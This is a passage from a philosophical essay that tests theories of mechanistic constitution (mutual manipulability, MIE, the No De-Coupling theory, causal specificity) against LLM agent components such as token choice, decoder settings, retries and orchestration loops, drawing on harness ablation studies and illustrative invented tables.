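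The third removal failed because the loop rejected the models' tool calls. After finding a tool through the search function, the models called it by its own name instead of using the separate command. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 runs on medical calculations, though Qwen still reached the same score, using three times as many tokens. Running tools therefore depends on the network writing calls that the code accepts, but a model may recover from rejected calls by using more tokens.

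Researchers have paid less attention to stopping, and MH-Lab kept it fixed. *AutoLab* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It moved four models to mini-swe-agent, where they tended to submit their work too early on tasks that reward repeated improvement. It then added a prompt that discouraged stopping early, but this isn't a clean test because it changes the input as well as the time of stopping. An experimenter could instead keep the prompt the same, let the agent continue past its first submission, and compare that submission with the work ten rounds later.

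Removing one part of the code can disable several activities. In an agent that *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) examines, a gate and a checkpoint both depend on a ledger, so removing the ledger disables all three. We also cannot add up the results of separate removals. *Harness^2* (2026) removed prompts, skills and scripts in turn from a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each removal lowered the scores, but the paper does not claim that the losses add up to the harness's total benefit.

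Replacing a rule can again be more informative than removing it. The agent in *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) stores lessons from earlier tasks in a memory and a graph of workflow steps. Its average score was 83.09, which fell to 77.34 without the memory and to 79.50 without the graph. Keeping both but replacing the specialised procedure for updating them with a generic one lowered the score to 73.38, less than after either removal. For this agent, what the code stores seems to matter more than whether it has a store.

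These are mostly inhibitory experiments. They support the claim that keeping text, planning and handling tool calls can each affect the outcome. Logs of the runs can provide the CR2* evidence. The case would be much stronger if an experiment also drove one of these activities in a run that would otherwise fail, as CR1e requires.

### When the network takes over a function

Removing the planning function left Qwen's score on the browser tasks unchanged. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B scored almost nothing and stopped much sooner, with its median run falling from 176.5 rounds to 63. This may be because Qwen kept track of its own progress and GPT-OSS did not, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. The planning function did help Qwen produce the required output on the calculation tasks. Removing it raised the number of runs without that output from 24 to 47 of 96, though the average score hardly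 changed.

Other results also suggest that some models depend on the loop more than others. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) removed the controller, the part that coordinates a run, from harnesses built for three models. Scores on NewtonBench fell by 13.36 points for a Gemini model, 4.79 for a Qwen model and 1.03 for GPT-OSS. But the controllers did different things in the three harnesses, so the models' abilities are only one possible explanation. In Yao and colleagues' study, models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, the share of tasks fully completed varied by 9.12 points.

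As *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* anticipates, training can move a function from the software into the weights. Suppose the invoice agent's loop prompts the model for a plan at the start of each task, and a newer model also writes a plan in its reasoning trace. Removing the loop's planning step may then change nothing, either because the step was always irrelevant or because the network makes up for its loss, as one kidney does when the other is removed.

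The method in *SHarP* (2026) removed components from four harnesses, cutting token costs by at least 10% while leaving performance comparable. The paper takes this as evidence of substantial redundancy. But a component that never affected the result, such as a log writer, could also be removed without loss, so the finding doesn't show whether the removed components were backups or simply irrelevant to performance.

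To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to inhibit each version of the function separately, then both together. To inhibit the network's version, the software could check each new sentence and resample any that states a plan, much as Macar and colleagues resampled sentences until an idea stayed out of a trace. The table gives invented success rates under each explanation.

| | Network free to plan | Network's planning suppressed, if the two plans are redundant | Network's planning suppressed, if the loop's plan is irrelevant |
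|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's plan present | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Loop's plan removed | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An ordinary ablation measures the first column, which is the same under both explanations. If suppressing the network's plans also left success at 0.80 in every case, the task might not need a plan, or the network might be planning in its activations without writing anything down. The experimenter should also resample an equal number of sentences that contain no plan, in case resampling itself lowers success.

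Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, propose a related intervention for a different purpose. They object that in some benchmarks fixed code makes decisions that the outcome depends on, so the score is poor evidence of the model's ability. Their protocol transfers those decisions to the model. If the score stays about the same, the model can make the decisions, but this doesn't show that the code contributed nothing when it made them.

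The redundant pattern in the table shows that either the loop's plan or the network's own plan would be enough, but not which one the agent follows when both are present. To find out, the experimenter can make the two disagree. Suppose the network's plan includes checking the refunds file, and the experimenter replaces the loop's plan with one from another run that omits this file. If the final list now contains mistakes about refunds, the loop's plan influenced the answer in that run. If the list stays correct and the trace follows the network's plan, the loop's plan was probably an unused backup. The same loop could give the first result with an older model and the second with a newer one.

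## Telling a component from a background condition

The pedal axle of a bicycle turns inside the bottom bracket, a bearing shell fixed in the frame. Craver and colleagues ask which of these parts belong to the mechanism that turns pressure on the pedals into forward motion. The axle clearly does, since it turns when someone pedals, and the bicycle moves if someone turns the axle directly. The bracket is a harder case. Pedalling won't move the bicycle without it, but the bracket stays the same whether or not anyone pedals, and changing it can't drive the bicycle along a flat road. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component because it takes part in an event between the pedalling and the motion. They think every mechanism depends on stable structures of this kind, such as the worm's ALML neuron, which exists whether or not anyone touches the worm.

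In 2007, Craver judged a similar case differently. In a word-stem completion task, people see the first few letters of a word and supply the rest. They need a beating heart to do this, but Craver called the heartbeat a background condition because giving someone the task does not change it. Baumgartner and Casini point out that the new theory departs from the old one here. If a part can be a component without responding to the input, it is hard to see why the bracket belongs to its mechanism but the heart does not.

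An agent's decoder settings and time limit raise the same difficulty. But a setting is a standing condition only as long as the code doesn't change it. If the retry logic raises the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 after a failed attempt, the temperature depends on how the first attempt went, and therefore on the problem the agent is solving. It can then pass CR2*, the top-down condition of matched interlevel experiments (MIE).

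An agent's power supply could pass in both directions, since longer runs use more electricity and cutting the power stops the run. Craver faced the same difficulty with the heart. As Krickel explains, a torturous word-stem task might affect the heartbeat, and damaging the heart would end the task. Craver replied that such a task is outside the context of the explanation. That reply doesn't work for electricity, because long problems are part of an agent's ordinary work. Matching is more useful here, since a power cut is far outside the normal range, and small variations within that range don't change any tokens.

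### Three readings of "between"

Craver and colleagues hold that a component is causally between a phenomenon's input and its output. Baumgartner and Casini distinguish three things this could mean.

On the path reading, a part is between the input and the output if it lies on a chain of causes leading from one to the other. This fits the diagrams that Craver and colleagues draw, but it makes Matching redundant. There can also be a path whose first cause never affects its last. Baumgartner and Casini give the example of finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. If testosterone affects hair growth only when it falls below some threshold, and the drug cannot lower it that far, then the drug does not affect hair growth by this route, even though it affects testosterone and testosterone affects hair growth.

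An orchestration loop could have the same structure. Suppose longer problems produce longer contexts, and the loop summarises any context over 100,000 tokens. If no problem produces more than 20,000 tokens, context length never affects the answer by triggering a summary.

The process reading is stricter because it requires at least one set of background conditions in which a change in the input changes the part, and that change in the part changes the output. This excludes the finasteride case and gives Matching a purpose. The objection is that MIE can succeed even when there is no such process, as the two-path example below shows.

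Neither reading includes the bracket, because pedalling does not affect it. Baumgartner and Casini therefore consider a modulation reading, on which a component either lies on the path or alters what happens along it. Their example is oxygen. A burning match starts a forest fire only if there is oxygen, but the match does not cause the oxygen to be there. Match and oxygen are two separate causes of the fire:

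match → fire ← oxygen

Statisticians call an effect with two such causes a collider, and it produces a recognisable pattern in data. For example, the invented agent needs 25 seconds for each attempt, and solves ordinary problems with probability 0.6 per attempt and harder ones with probability 0.3. Half the problems are harder, and the developers randomly assign a limit of 30 seconds, which leaves time for one attempt, or 60 seconds, which leaves time for two.

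| | Success with 30 seconds | Success with 60 seconds | Share of successful runs that had 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems | 0.60 | 0.84 | 58% |
| Harder problems | 0.30 | 0.51 | 63% |

Across all runs, the time limit is unrelated to the problem's difficulty. Among successful runs the two are related, because an agent that solved a harder problem is more likely to have had extra time. This pattern shows that the limit and the problem both affect the result, but it doesn't show that the limit is a step between the problem and the answer.

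Baumgartner and Casini argue that the modulation reading contradicts itself. To be causally between two things, a part must be causally related to both, and a standing condition is not causally related to the input. Being in the right place at the right time doesn't distinguish the bracket from the friction of the tyres or the weight of the frame. One could also call the bracket part of the structure that makes the process possible, as a brain makes thoughts possible, but then it would no longer be a step in the causal process.

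Craver and colleagues could accept a less unified account in which a component is either causally between the input and the output or a standing condition of the process between them. Gravity, moderate temperatures and oxygen would then be components of nearly everything. To count the bracket but not gravity as a component, they would have to require that a standing condition be part of the bicycle. But their revision no longer refers to a whole system such as the bicycle, because they thought such references had caused much of the earlier trouble.

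This objection is convincing. It does not show that standing conditions are unimportant, only that "causally between" is the wrong description of them.

### Three successful experiments and no influence

Baumgartner and Casini's case against MIE on the process reading uses two paths from input to output. One goes through the candidate, Φ, and the other through a second part, Ω, which is on whenever the input is on. A background condition, Δ, has three settings, and the way each path works varies across them.

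| Setting of Δ | When Φ is on | When the output is on |
|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | Always | When Ω and Φ are both on |
| δ₂ | Only if someone switches it on | When Φ is on |
| δ₃ | When the input is on | When Ω is on, whatever Φ does |

Now suppose that researchers happen to run each experiment in a different setting:

1. CR1i takes place in δ₁. They turn on the input, and Ω, Φ and the output are all on. When they switch Φ off, the output goes off.
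2. CR1e takes place in δ₂. They switch Φ on, and the output comes on.
3. CR2* takes place in δ₃. They turn on the input and find that both Φ and the output come on.

Matching also holds, because Φ has the same two values, on and off, throughout. But the input affects Φ only in δ₃, where Φ cannot affect the output. Influence does not travel from the input through Φ to the output in any setting, so on the process reading, MIE wrongly classifies Φ as a component.

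A software company could create the same situation by accident. Suppose its agent runs in three modes and can make a second attempt at a problem. The candidate component is starting the second attempt.

| Mode | When a second attempt starts | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | On every problem | An answer, but only if both attempts agree |
| Sampling | On one problem in ten, picked at random | The second answer if there is one, otherwise the first |
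| Shadow | On problems of more than 100 words | The first answer; the second goes into a log for the developers |

In agreement mode, a tester blocks the second attempt, and a user who would have received the right answer receives nothing. In sampling mode, the tester starts a second attempt in a run whose first answer was wrong, and the user receives a right answer. In shadow mode, the tester submits a 300-word problem and observes that a second attempt starts before the user receives the right answer. A short problem does not trigger a second attempt.

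All three experiments succeed, and the activity is the same in each. But shadow mode is the only setting in which the problem determines whether a second attempt starts, and in that mode the second answer never reaches the user. A tester could easily make this mistake by taking the CR2* evidence from a live service's logs and running the other experiments on a test version.

The mistake becomes clear when we consider each mode separately. In agreement and sampling modes, CR2* fails because a second attempt is just as likely on a short problem as on a long one. In shadow mode, CR1i fails because the user receives the same first answer with or without the second attempt.

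Baumgartner and Casini recommend testing the kidneys by blocking one path and watching the other. If the background stays the same, this test also shows that Ω is a component and Φ is not. When the researcher holds Ω at the value it would have had if nobody had changed the input, changing the input makes no difference to the output in any of the three settings. When the researcher holds Φ fixed instead, the input still affects the output in δ₃.

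The test is easy to run on software. The tester feeds the word count of a different problem to the rule that starts second attempts, and changes nothing else in the run. In this agent, the answer stays the same in every mode.

### Why MIE cannot exclude anything

MIE is only a sufficient condition, so a part that fails it may still be a component. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that MIE cannot be a neutral test in the debate about extended cognition, because it can support the claim that something outside the brain is part of a cognitive process but never the opposite claim.

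MIE therefore cannot establish that the network alone makes up the mechanism of an agent's reasoning. Its positive results still stand, because each rests on its own experiments. But concluding that the rest of the software is background, because MIE has not identified it as a component, requires a premise that the test does not supply.

To exclude a part, we need a condition that every component must meet. On the process reading, every component must carry influence from the problem to the answer. Baumgartner and Casini think the path-blocking test can show, in ideal conditions, that a part carries no such influence, and with software we can often check this by reading the code, as with the log writer. On this reading, though, the bracket and fixed decoder settings no longer count as components.

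### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini prefer another way to exclude things. The incoherence objection to mutual manipulability (MM) was that nobody can change a whole without also changing some of its parts. Their No De-Coupling theory turns this obstacle into the definition of constitution. A part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to at least one set of candidates that meets four conditions:

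- Parthood: what the members of the set do takes place within the space and time that the phenomenon occupies.
- Coupling: every known cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set, and does so by a separate route.
- Minimality: no member is superfluous. If researchers removed any one of them, Coupling would fail.
- No De-Coupling: Coupling continues to hold whatever further causes researchers take into account.

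The theory counts both kidneys as components of the mechanism that regulates the blood, although they may belong to different minimal sets. It excludes the bracket because the causes of the bicycle's motion do not affect the bracket.

Nobody can try every possible cause, so the inference to constitution still rests on a failure, so far, to find one that changes the whole without changing its parts. Common causes can explain why a whole and its parts change together, but not why nobody can ever change the whole alone. Baumgartner and Casini say that Serban and Holm (2020) argue, in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments*, that this theory describes scientific practice more faithfully than MM does.

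Baumgartner and Casini have not applied the theory to software, so the verdicts below extend it. Suppose the phenomenon is an agent's production of a reasoning trace, and the proposed set consists of the prompt, the weights, the settings and the seed. Apart from rounding, these four determine the trace. In ordinary use, whatever changes the trace also changes one of them, so Coupling seems to hold. But an experimenter can write "Wait" into a trace, as Muennighoff and colleagues did. This changes the trace but none of the four, so the set fails No De-Coupling.

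A better set consists of the steps in which the software selects a token and adds it to the text. Anything that changes the trace, including the experimenter who writes "Wait", has to change at least one of these steps. None of them is superfluous, because one token can change while the others stay the same. Token choice is therefore a component. This result is almost trivial, since a trace consists of the tokens that these steps add.

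The network qualifies through other sets, much as each kidney might. One such set consists of any single pass through the network and all the token choices from that point on. A change to an earlier token alters the pass's input, and a change to a later token alters one of the choices. Both the pass and the choices are needed for Coupling, so the theory allows both the network and the decoder to count as components.

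A fixed temperature does not qualify as a component. A new random number can change the trace without changing the temperature, so the temperature alone is not coupled to the trace. A new temperature can change the trace only by changing a token choice, so adding temperature to the set of token choices is redundant and is excluded by the minimality requirement.

Krickel doubts that theories of this kind can exclude background conditions. Stopping someone's heart affects both the heartbeat and the word-stem task, so the heartbeat looks as closely coupled to the task as a real component would be. Her argument is mainly about the versions by Romero and by Baumgartner and Gebharter. Minimality blocks the argument at least in the case of temperature.

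To test whether retries are components, we have to take a longer process as the phenomenon, from the user's problem to the answer the user receives. A retry by itself is not coupled to this process, because a new random number can change the first attempt without causing a retry. But the first attempt and the retries together form a coupled set if we count each retry as including the attempt it starts. Neither is superfluous, because a false report from the checker can add a retry without changing the first attempt.

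The result changes if we divide the process more finely and list the text of every attempt separately in the set. The code's starting a second attempt is then superfluous, because the second text appears whenever the code starts one. So the theory supports counting a whole retry as a component, including the network's work in it, but not necessarily the few lines of code that start it. A tester who cares about those lines learns more from blocking or triggering them.

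Krickel also objects that these theories represent a phenomenon by a single variable, although different parts matter at different stages. This objection is more damaging here. If we describe the agent's work only by the number it reports, the steps that write the number's digits are sufficient by themselves for the coupling. Minimality therefore removes the earlier choice of "primes", even though that choice led to the wrong number. To keep it, we have to describe the phenomenon as the whole trace.

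### Deciding what the agent is

MM and the No De-Coupling theory both require a component to be part of the whole. Baumgartner and Casini use a thin notion of parthood, on which one thing is part of another if the region of space and time it occupies lies inside the other's. They note that philosophers of mechanisms usually take parthood relations for granted. This is reasonable for a worm, because its skin marks where it ends and its surroundings begin.

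Software has no such boundary. Many companies build agents by sending text to a model provider. The provider's computers run the network and the decoder, while the orchestration loop and the retry logic run on the company's own machines. The parthood condition then depends on what we take the whole to be:

| The whole is | Token choice | Retry logic |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Outside | Outside |
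| The provider's service | Inside | Outside |
| The network with all its control code | Inside | Inside |

Anyone who applies the condition to the first row excludes the decoder before doing any experiment. MIE instead requires an input and an output, which someone still has to choose.

Krickel offers a reason to start with the widest whole. Being a part is necessary but not sufficient for being a component, so excluding something from the whole immediately rules it out as a component, while including it leaves the question open. In the No De-Coupling theory, defining the whole broadly does little harm because the other conditions still exclude fixed settings.

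### Is anything left besides causation?

MIE tests only causal claims, and some philosophers conclude that it no longer concerns constitution at all. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that MIE reduces constitutive relations to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through something in between. In her view, Craver and colleagues escape the incoherence objection by replacing wholes and parts with sequences in time, which removes whatever made constitution distinctive. She finds that experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, establish mediation without needing a constitutive interpretation. She thinks the strength of mechanistic research lies in its methods for studying complicated causal structures at several scales.

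Craver and colleagues partly agree with Şerban that constitutive relevance amounts to a kind of causal mediation, and they call this convergence with statistical work on causation "a desired outcome, not a result to be shunned". Both sides largely accept the same description of the experiments but disagree about whether the word "constitution" still adds anything to it.

The reduction is useful for control code because we can measure how much a part mediates, and so learn more than whether it is a component. In the invented agent with up to two retries, retrying adds 0.336 to the chance of success on ordinary problems and 0.357 on harder ones. Harder problems trigger more retries, but each retry is less likely to succeed. Retrying therefore narrows the gap in success between the two kinds of problem only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.279.

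Kistler thinks both sides of the debate are wrong about levels. He calls the model that results from MIE flat, because it contains a chain of causes but nothing that represents the whole mechanism. Real mechanisms have parts that have parts of their own. He argues that if constitution is only a place in a causal chain, then, paradoxically, there are no levels.

An agent illustrates his worry. A task contains attempts, an attempt contains token choices, and each choice contains arithmetic on the network's scores. All of these lie between the user's problem and the answer, but a single chain from one to the other would not show that a token choice is part of an attempt rather than a step before or after it.

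Kistler also rejects a 2020 account by Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, which relies on interventions that change a part and the whole at the same moment, while directly changing no more than one activity at each lower level. He objects that such interventions can work only for the first activity in a chain, since the later ones change later. Even the first activity poses a problem if several parts act in parallel, as the worm's touch neurons do. Both problems would arise for an agent, because a trace is a long chain of choices and each pass through the network involves many parallel calculations.

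In his alternative, researchers first build a separate causal model for each candidate, using the familiar top-down and bottom-up experiments. They then merge these models, using what they know about where and when each activity takes place. For an agent, time stamps would show that the 400 token choices of a first attempt fall within that attempt, and that the retry begins after it.

Kistler also suggests adding standing conditions to entities and activities as a basic category of mechanistic explanation. A fixed temperature seems best treated as a standing condition. It may explain why two copies of an agent behave differently on the same problem, but it cannot by itself explain why one copy gives different answers to two problems, because the temperature was the same for both. An explanation of the agent should mention the temperature, but should not list it among the steps that lead from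 a problem to its answer.

### How finely a factor controls the answer

We could rank factors by causal specificity instead of dividing them strictly into components and background conditions. Causal specificity is how finely changes in a factor control changes in the output. Damaging the heart ends a word-stem task, but no adjustment to the heartbeat makes someone complete a stem with one word instead of another. James Woodward introduced the idea in 2010. As Krickel reports, Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton use it to separate components from background conditions. They suggest comparing the specificity of factors inside and outside the brain. Similar specificity would be a new argument for extended cognition.

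We can roughly measure a factor's specificity as the amount of information, in bits, that its value provides about the next token. As an example, we can use the three tokens A, B and C, with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.

| Factor | How the experimenter varies it | Information about which token comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice | Sets A, B or C equally often | 1.58 bits |
| Random number for the draw | Any value from 0 to 1, at a temperature of 1 | 1.28 bits |
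| Temperature | 1 or 0.5, equally often | 0.03 bits |
| Power supply | Any level at which the computer runs | 0 bits |

The scores depend on which values the experimenter tries, and a wider range of temperatures would give temperature a higher score. Small effects on single tokens can also add up over a long trace. But the ranking matches the intuition that the power supply is a background condition and that setting the temperature gives coarser control than choosing a token.

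The random number scores almost as high on specificity as token choice does, but the problem does not affect it. Specificity therefore can't replace CR2*. It is better used as an additional measure of how much control a factor has, once we know whether that factor responds to the problem.

Krickel thinks specificity is promising for ruling out the heartbeat, gravity and oxygen as components, but that it does not identify which components are cognitive. Her example of the nudged arm shows that the arm movements in the block-copying task are specific too. A tool-call parser is also specific, since changing one character of a command can change the result, but that doesn't make parsing part of the reasoning.

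### Verdicts on six parts of an agent

The verdicts below come from applying each criterion to the experiments on decoders, retries and loops, and the philosophers did not make them. The verdicts assume the whole is the network with all its control code. For token choice, settings and seed, the phenomenon is a trace and its answer, and for the other parts it is a complete task. The verdicts in the MM column leave aside the incoherence objection and assume the criterion is necessary and sufficient. "No verdict" means the part fails at least one condition of MIE, which leaves open whether it is a component.

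| Part | MM | MIE | No De-Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice | Component | Component in runs where a choice affects the answer | Component, if the phenomenon is the whole trace |
| Fixed decoder settings | Not a component, because the problem does not change them | No verdict; Craver and colleagues could include them, as they include the bracket | Not a component |
| Random seed | Not a component, because the problem does not change it | No verdict | Not a component |
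| Retry | Component | Component in runs where a retry leads to the answer | Component, together with the attempt it starts |
| Loop functions, such as dropping old text or running tools | Component if they respond to the task and affect the result | Probable for several, but few studies have tested CR1e | Open; depends on how finely we divide the process |
| Power supply | Component only if a power cut counts as a relevant intervention | No verdict, because a power cut violates Matching | Not a component, because Minimality removes it |
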